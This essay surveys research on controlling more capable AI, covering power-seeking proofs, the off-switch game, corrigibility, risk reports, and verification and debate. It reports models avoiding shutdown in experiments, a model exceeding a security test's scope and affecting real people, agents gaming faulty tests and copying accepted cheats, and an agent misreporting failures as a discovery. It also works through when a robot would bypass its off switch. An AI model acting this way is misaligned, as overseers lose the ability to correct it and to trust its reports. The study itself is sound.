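In 1993, when programs could already beat almost every human player, Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments to see if they could play even better. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, tried this in 1998 against Veselin Topalov, with a computer at each player's side. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) recounts that Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In a 2005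 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers came first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their better method of working with the machines.

For some years these teams were a favourite example of partnership. Then the programs became so strong that a player who overruled the program was more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs and gives them days to think about a move, but nearly every game between the leading players now ends in a draw, so any contribution people still make rarely affects the score.

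Results outside chess were mixed even before the current models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Much depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. Teams did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation. The AI systems in these experiments are now very old,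 and if the same pattern holds with better ones, human partners should now lower the score more often.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference works. But GPT-4 alone scored about as high as the doctors who used it, so the trial found no measurable benefit from adding a doctor.

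The human partner can also limit how useful a tool is. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots that received the full description named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some left out important details, and some didn't pick up the right answer when the chatbot gave it. The participants were members of the public, not doctors, and the chatbots were old. Still, a machine that works through conversation can lose most of its usefulness when an untrained person uses it, whereas a crane keeps most of its strength.

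A study in working clinics is more encouraging. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. In some visits, an AI system checked the clinician's notes in the background and warned them if something looked wrong. Clinicians with this help made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. They still examined the patients, which the AI couldn't do, and decided what to do, and the AI depended on their notes. The study didn't test the AI without clinicians, so it can't show how much the clinicians contributed.

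Microsoft AI reports more dramatic results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), which describes a study published in Science comparing the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist doctors on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and doctors with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Nobody tested a doctor working with MAI-DxO. With a difference this large, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found would suggest that a doctor who often overruled the system would reduce its accuracy, but this is a guess without a trial.

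People now work alongside strong models in research too. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 on making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot shows that a better model helps the person using it a lot, but it can't show how much the person adds to the model's work, because both groups paired people with a model.

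Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are the best evidence here that people still add a good deal. The first round, in October 2026, covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

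Two weeks after that round, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's capabilities index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In Hong's November test it still fell short of the standard for employees on every task, though its average was 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%. On the research tasks in that test, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are largely failures to judge what is worth doing and whether it has been done well, which, in the analogy, is left to people.

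This division of labour may not be permanent. Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over other tasks as models reach the standard for each. Epoch's staff had an advantage because Epoch wrote the standard and they knew what it wanted. That seems fair, since a machine that works for someone should be judged by what that person wants.

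None of these studies measures control directly. A site manager who would only slow the work down by operating the crane still decides what gets built, and someone who runs a chess program can close it whenever she likes, even though she adds nothing to its moves. But the studies do show how much accuracy may be lost by keeping a person involved. If a doctor's right to overrule the machine leads to more wrong diagnoses, a hospital has a good medical reason to take that right away. No builder has ever had a comparable reason to let a crane run without its operator. Doctors who stop making diagnoses may also lose the skill they would need to check the machine's.

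### Where the analogy fails

According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Dally said in March 2026 that he dreams of telling an AI model to design a new graphics chip and going skiing for a couple of days while it works. This ambition doesn't fit the comparison with power tools very well, because a carpenter has to operate the drill herself.

Yet Dally would probably still be in charge. He would have decided that Nvidia needed a new chip and what the chip was for. When he got back, his engineers could measure the design's speed and power use, and discard it if they didn't like it. Even if the machine were much better at designing chips than anyone at Nvidia, the company would still be using it as a tool in the sense that matters for control.

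Now suppose he asks the machine to decide what Nvidia should make for the next ten years. He can't specify in advance everything a good answer should take into account, and the machine is better than he is at seeing the options. If the plan goes badly in its third year, he may not be able to tell whether the machine made a mistake or is accepting an early loss for a later gain. He could ask the machine, but then he would be relying on it to judge its own work.

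So the analogy fails when a machine is better than people at the thinking they use to direct it, rather than at some particular level of intelligence. That thinking includes deciding what is worth doing and recognising whether it has been done. A machine can be far better than people at another kind of thinking and leave them in charge, as chess programs have done for decades. Epoch's results suggest that the best models of late 2026 have not reached the point of failure in ordinary research work. A superintelligence would be past it by definition, because directing a machine is intellectual work. People might still control such a machine, but the example of the crane is no reason to expect that they would.

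## Whether a more intelligent machine would seek power or accept correction

People who fear superintelligence have an analogy of their own, with a gorilla in place of the crane. A gorilla is far stronger than a human being, yet its survival now depends mostly on what humans do with its forest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in 2016 that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably be wishing they hadn't. Three years later Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, made the same point with chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it. The argument has three steps:

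1. Humans rule other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become more intelligent than humans.
3. So machines may come to rule humans.

Intelligence roughly explains why humans dominate other species, but it took a long time to have this effect. People with brains much like ours lived for most of the last 300,000 years without endangering gorillas as a species. Farming, writing, guns and cooperation among very large numbers of people made the difference, and these all depend on intelligence but took a long time to develop. A machine might not need so long, since it would start with nearly everything people have written down and its owners could run thousands of copies.

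The argument concludes only that machines *may* come to rule, which is hard to deny. To show that they probably will, it needs a premise about what the machines would aim at, which Vinge's comparison with rabbits also lacked. Machines could come to rule without aiming to, just as people came to rule gorillas because they wanted farmland, timber and minerals from the places where gorillas lived. So we would not be safe just because a machine had nothing against us.

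### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun answered this kind of argument in a social media post covered by The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He has no doubt that AI will one day exceed people in every intellectual domain, but he rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that people form hierarchies because they have a drive to dominate, which is stronger in some people than in others and has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". The smartest person in a company, for example, does not automatically become the boss. Since people will design the machines and set their goals, he thinks they can leave this drive out and build a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". Humans, who do want to dominate, would remain the "apex species".

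Entrepreneur reports that LeCun also told Dally that working with people smarter than him is "the greatest thing in the world".

He is right that being clever doesn't make anyone want to be in charge. His example of the company is less reassuring. Able employees follow a less able boss partly because the boss can dismiss them, they need the salary and the courts will enforce the contract. They are also usually better than the boss at something in particular, such as chip design, and not at everything, including office politics. Even so, subordinates sometimes take over. In 751 Pepin the Short, who ran the Frankish kingdom for the king as mayor of the palace, deposed him and took the crown.

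The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate intelligence from power in a different way in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more power than their prehistoric ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, though their brains are about the same. On this view, people lose control of a machine only if its capability turns into power and that power then escapes control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence give up too early on keeping capability from turning into power, and so rely entirely on alignment. A company can, for example, limit which accounts a machine may use and how much it may spend, however clever the machine is.

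This argument is better than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on getting the machine's aims right. But it requires people to keep withholding power from machines that would be more useful with it. The two steps are also not fully independent, since a very intelligent machine would presumably be good at getting around the limits or persuading someone to lift them.

### Instrumental goals

Russell replied to LeCun that a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no drive to dominate or instinct for self-preservation. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to stop them.

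Instrumental goals, such as getting money, gaining computing power or staying switched on, are pursued because they help with almost any other goal. A machine that is good at reaching its goals will pick steps that make success more likely, and these will often include pursuing instrumental goals, whatever its final goal is. The researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom generalised it in 2012.

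Bostrom combined this with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. LeCun could accept the thesis, since it implies that greater intelligence won't produce a wish to dominate, but it implies that greater intelligence won't produce kindness either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell answered that the program might understand this and carry on anyway, because nobody had made those problems count against its plan.

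In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) accuses Bostrom of conflating two claims: that people could do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed the goal of wiping out humanity, and that it will form that goal. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first. He adds that agency comes in degrees and is separate from intelligence. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar expected machines to acquire this kind of agency gradually, which he thought would give people plenty of protection.

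The logical point is good and also applies to the gorilla argument. The prediction looks less accurate now, because current agents could plan and book the trip to Christchurch, and the companies that make them are competing to give them more independence.

Instrumental goals are supposed to fill the gap Agar found by explaining why a machine with a harmless final goal might still come into conflict with people. How well they explain this depends on the final goal. A robot that must fetch one cup of coffee has little use for a bank account, and it would probably fail to bring the coffee if it fought everyone who came near its switch. For a small task, cooperating with people is usually the better plan. This is a serious objection to the coffee example, but it weakens as goals become larger and more open-ended, and as the machine becomes more likely to win a fight with people.

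The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A machine with such a goal may be unable to predict how much computing power it will need, so it has a reason to keep acquiring more.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts the argument from instrumental goals into mathematical form. It uses a standard model in which a machine moves between states of the world. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible total score.

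Suppose a machine must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where it will be switched off for good. The right door leads to three rooms, and it can choose one and stay there forever. Each room has a score, but we don't know which score is highest. If all orderings of the scores are equally likely, going right is optimal with probability 3/4. The machine in this example has no instinct for survival, and goes right only because more of the rooms that might be best are there.

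Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by the average score a machine could get from a given position across many reward functions. If each room's score is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in the "off" room averages 1/2, one that can choose the better of two rooms averages 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three averages 3/4. They proved that in many environments where someone can shut a machine down, most reward functions make it optimal for the machine to keep its options open.

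The example of the doors and rooms assumes nothing about psychology, so it answers the charge that only people who project human psychology onto machines would expect them to seek power. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for instance, has blamed such fears on "a parochial alpha-male psychology".

A result about "most reward functions" doesn't show that a particular machine will seek power, because "most" is measured over all possible reward functions and designers don't choose among them at random. If designers reward being switched off on request highly enough, the optimal policy is to be switched off when asked. Turner and colleagues note that, under their own measure of power, "off" is the most powerful state if it is the only one that ever earns a reward.

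Gaining more options is also not always the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a proof that an action can lead to more power without being more likely to be optimal, because gaining power can be a detour. Power in this sense is power over the environment, so a machine that keeps its options open by staying switched on does not thereby gain power over people, although it arguably does if they want it off.

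The largest gap is between optimal policies and trained systems. No training process finds the optimal policy for anything as complicated as running a company, and Turner and colleagues left the step to learned policies for later work. Turner and Tadepalli took part of that step in 2022. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), their result covers a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect from one goal to another, whether or not they act optimally. But Turner has also argued that trained systems don't try to maximise reward. Reward shapes a model's habits during training, somewhat as treats shape a dog's, and those habits may not amount to a plan for getting reward. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether today's best models treat shutdown as something to avoid.

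### The off-switch game

If being certain of its goal gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch, perhaps the machine should be uncertain. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, studies a robot whose only aim is to do what is good for a particular person, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

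Suppose the action would be worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The robot compares its choices:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Deferring to a person who errs 30% of the time: 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8

The robot does best to defer, even to the person who makes mistakes. A faultless person lets the action go ahead only when it is good, so the robot collects the 10 and avoids the 20. If she reaches for the switch, the robot learns that the action is bad and has no reason to stop her. This works only if the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If lightning triggered the off switch, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off, and it could always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself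 off.

Suppose the robot then learns more, and the chance of a good result is now 0.95. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, while deferring to the person who errs is worth only 6.35. A robot whose only goal is her good will now bypass her.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a faultless person | Deferring to a person who errs 30% of the time | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
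|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.35 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.87 | 2% |

The robot stops deferring to the person once a good result is likely enough, because she then prevents fewer disasters but still blocks good actions. When the chance of a good result is 95%, she wrongly stops a good action in 28.5% of cases and rightly stops a bad one in 3.5%. With these payoffs, the robot defers to her only while that chance is between about 46% and 82%. Below that range, it would switch itself off without asking.

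Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person errs 30% of the time when 10 points are at stake, their formula makes her err only about 16% of the time when the action would cost 20. Deferring is then worth about 3.0 in the first case and 6.5 in the second, so the robot still bypasses her at 95%. For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, they proved that

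incentive to defer = σ² × r − |μ| × c

where μ is the value the robot expects from the action and σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. The person's responsiveness, r, is how much more likely she is to allow the action as it gets better for her, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours deferring, and careless overruling counts against it.

The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Withholding the switch is uncontroversial because the car has a clear job and the toddler can't judge how well it is doing it. But the capability gap could leave adults in the same position as the toddler. As a machine becomes more capable, it has fewer doubts for people to resolve, and it more often faces decisions that people get wrong.

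Later papers extend the result without removing this problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

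Russell proposed in 2016 that a machine should start out uncertain about human values, learn about them by watching people's choices, and perhaps never become completely certain. The example above shows that avoiding complete certainty isn't enough, since the robot bypasses the person at 95% certainty. Designers could keep the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A superintelligence would also have many sources of information besides the person, and they warned that a robot with such sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

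Whether the robot should go ahead depends on whether its 95% estimate is accurate. If it is, the person is better off by 2.15 points on average when the robot ignores her than when it defers. If the robot is overconfident and the true chance is still 60%, acting is worth −2 on average, while deferring would be worth 1.8. People would want the switch most in this case, but the robot's overconfidence would lead it to treat the switch as unnecessary.

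All of this also assumes that the robot aims at the person's good. If it aims at something else, her decision to switch it off is not evidence about that aim, so the robot no longer has this reason to defer to her.

### Correction as a separate aim

Corrigibility is a machine's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. In the off-switch game, the robot is corrigible only because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Other researchers want machines to stay corrigible even without that uncertainty.

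Nate Soares and colleagues tried to do this in *Corrigibility* (2015) by making the machine indifferent to being switched off. In the example, the robot expects 8.5 from acting, so its designers could credit it with 8.5 whenever a person switches it off. It would then gain nothing by blocking the person, but it would also gain nothing by keeping the switch in working order. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result Soares's group could get was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, rather than one with an incentive to let people correct it.

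A more direct approach is to make accepting correction an aim of its own that outranks the machine's estimate of what is best. Such a robot would defer even at 95%, accepting an expected loss of 2.15 points as protection in case it is wrong about itself. That loss seems small for one modest decision, but if a machine makes thousands of decisions a day, or is proposing a cure for a disease, many owners would be tempted to stop requiring it to defer.

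Someone also has to specify what counts as interfering with correction. If the rule only forbids touching the off switch, a persuasive enough machine could keep itself running indefinitely by talking its owner out of using the switch. A corrigible machine also accepts correction from whoever controls it, including a thief or a dictator. And if it has other aims, those aims give it a reason to weaken its corrigibility, unless accepting correction includes keeping that corrigibility intact.

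I think the hardest difficulty is one of testing.

A machine that defers to people because it is corrigible behaves like one that defers because it is unsure, as long as both are unsure. A test can distinguish them only once the machine is confident enough to overrule people, and by then a failed test could cause harm. Corrigibility is also of limited use if people can't tell when the machine needs correcting, a problem that researchers on scalable oversight are trying to solve.

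### What current systems do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. The company admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

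In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

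The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review's main finding is hard to extend to superintelligence, because limited capability is the one safeguard that a superintelligence would lack by definition. That safeguard may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

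There is also some direct evidence of unwanted behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models have acted to avoid shutdown in experimental scenarios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a British government security test, a model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. These cases show that such behaviour can occur, but not that the models have a lasting aim of gaining power.

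Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a minor form of disobedience in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

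When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work, and an automatic check labelled work "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, a third of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

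Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of a warning also mattered a lot. When an honest agent posted one in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, and 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

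Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

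These agents were not seeking power. They may have cheated because they took the "accepted" label as permission, or simply because they found working code in the record. The habit was also not very durable. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

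The models also differed in how often they cheated. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that training can make a model follow a rule even when its teammates break it, which gives some support to LeCun's confidence in designers. The result may not hold everywhere, since Vaid cites another group's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

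The result with the AI reviewer shows a difficulty for correction that the off-switch game leaves out. That game has one machine and one person, so stopping the machine ends the problem. In a team of agents, a reviewer can reject a cheat but leave it in the shared record, where the next agent can read how it was done. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

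## Checking work that people could not have done themselves

Somebody has to notice when a machine is wrong, even if it always accepts correction. People already have this difficulty with each other. A man hires a lawyer to contest a will because he can't tell a good legal argument from a bad one, but that also makes her mistakes hard for him to notice. Economists call anyone who acts for someone else an agent, and the person they act for the principal. The principal–agent problem is how the man can get his lawyer to serve his interests when she knows more than he does and he can't watch everything she does. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes controlling a superintelligence as a principal–agent problem, with humans as the principal.

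### How people direct experts they cannot match

A client can ask how a lawyer's earlier cases went. A track record is useful if the cases were similar, the results were clear and there were enough of them. If an expert has done 300 similar jobs without a failure, her failure rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would give her only about a 5% chance of such a run. But 300 jobs can't show whether she fails once in 1,000 or once in 10,000. Thousands of copies of a machine can work at once, so it can build up a record much faster than a person, and track records may become more useful for routine work. They are less useful for jobs that nobody has done before, which include much of what people would want from a superintelligence. A machine that behaved well only until the stakes were high would also have a perfect record up to that point.

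Rival experts can also help non-experts check work. In a trial, each lawyer has good reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument, and the judge only has to follow the dispute. This works if the rivals know about as much as each other and don't share interests or blind spots. Only another superintelligence could match a superintelligence. Two copies of one model would have most of the same faults, and models from different companies might share some, because they learn from much of the same text.

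The client could also agree to pay only if he wins, which gives the lawyer an incentive to try hard, because the client will know whether he has won. The nearest equivalent for machines is training, in which people reward results that look good to them, so they may reward results that are only convincing as well as those that are good. Punishment may not work. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that no penalty would make a digital mind keep a contract, because it could store copies of itself in many places. This assumes its owners can't stop it from copying itself.

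Finally, people can dismiss an expert. Voters can remove a government after a bad recession without knowing what it should have done instead. They sometimes punish governments for recessions that began abroad, but the threat of losing office still gives ministers a reason to avoid obvious disasters. Voters need to see that things have gone badly while there is still time to act, and they need someone else to elect. A country that dismissed one superintelligence might have to choose its replacement from others trained in much the same way.

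All of these methods depend on people recognising a good result, or at least a bad one. Whether the methods still work when the capability gap is very large therefore depends largely on the task. For example, a diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty, however good the chef is.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If she tries dividing by each prime number in order, she will find them on her 23rd attempt. If someone else tells her the numbers are 83 and 97, she can check with a single multiplication. For well-chosen numbers with hundreds of digits, the search is too long for any ordinary computer using published methods, but a laptop can still check the answer almost instantly.

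NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, there will always be problems for which a weak checker can use a much stronger solver.

Some claims are no easier to check than to discover. One example is enough to show that a program has a security hole, but a reviewer who looks for a week and finds nothing hasn't shown that it has none, since they may just have missed it. Many of the claims people would most like to check about a superintelligence are also claims that something is absent, such as the claim that its plan for a new power grid has no dangerous side effects.

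Mathematicians deal with claims about infinitely many cases by proving them. A proof is a finite series of steps that someone can check one at a time.

### What a proof checker guarantees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers containing full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which settle a question with a single case. Most of the others were general proofs, and mathematicians could not have refereed so many in the usual way within a few weeks.

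However, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Lean's core is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Checking a proof this way takes no mathematical talent, and the result does not depend on whether the author was brilliant, careless or dishonest. Someone with a laptop can therefore check the reasoning of a machine far better at mathematics than anyone alive.

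One of the results with a Lean proof was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is NP-hard. The Lean proof gave people a very good reason to believe the theorem before anyone could explain why it was true. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for years, but she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

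A proof that Lean accepts may still need checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, advises people to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's results by mid-November. Lean has had a bug that affected its ability to reject false proofs. An author can also slip in an extra axiom or leave a gap marked "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof. People can catch most of these problems mechanically by searching for gaps and axioms and running a second, independently written checker.

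It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's basic counting numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If someone used these numbers to define a company's profit as its revenue minus its costs, they could prove that no company ever makes a loss. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the error is in the definition.

A committee of five outside experts had to look for errors of this kind in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At the beginning of November, they were still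 comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

None of the five had to be able to find the proof, but they did need to know exactly what Yang–Mills theory is, which physicists had spent decades working out. If a machine proved a theorem about objects it had invented, a committee would have no standard definition to compare with the machine's, and might have to learn from the machine what the objects were.

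Lean's check also doesn't cover the paper that comes with the code. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that the two do not correspond. This doesn't make the theorem false, since a valid formal proof of the right statement is enough on its own. But a mathematician who studies only the paper learns an argument that Lean has not checked. Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no computer program could translate every piece of written mathematics into formal language without changing its meaning. People can still check an individual translation carefully, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

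### Verified but not understood

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that have passed Lean, but that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more strongly in *The Industrialization of Noise*, where they regard a sudden release of 722 papers as "industrial pollution". They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. They object to the release because this process depends on scarce human attention.

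They are right about attention, but Lean is better than human readers at some things. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. Lean is very good at catching such mistakes, which people easily miss. People are better placed to notice that a definition is odd, that a theorem is less interesting than it sounds, or that its main idea would solve another problem. To notice any of these things, they need to understand the proof, or at least the statement.

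A conference that let authors use AI could test for understanding separately, for instance by asking one author of each paper to explain the work on video. The video could show whether a person can answer for the work, which is close to what the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires, though it couldn't show that a proof is correct.

Verification is enough for some purposes. An engineer can safely rely on a verified theorem without reading its proof, because the theorem's statement specifies exactly what was proved. Nobody could write an equally exact statement of what it means to run a hospital well. A hospital board that wanted to rely on verification alone would first have to write down everything it cared about, and would probably leave something out.

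### Debate and weak-to-strong training

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, including on tasks for which nobody can write a proof. One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides between them. Suppose one system claims that a company's accounts are sound and the other replies that an invoice on page 212 appears twice. The judge can check page 212 instead of auditing the whole company. Debate can therefore turn a claim that there are no errors, which is hard to check, into an argument about one possible error.

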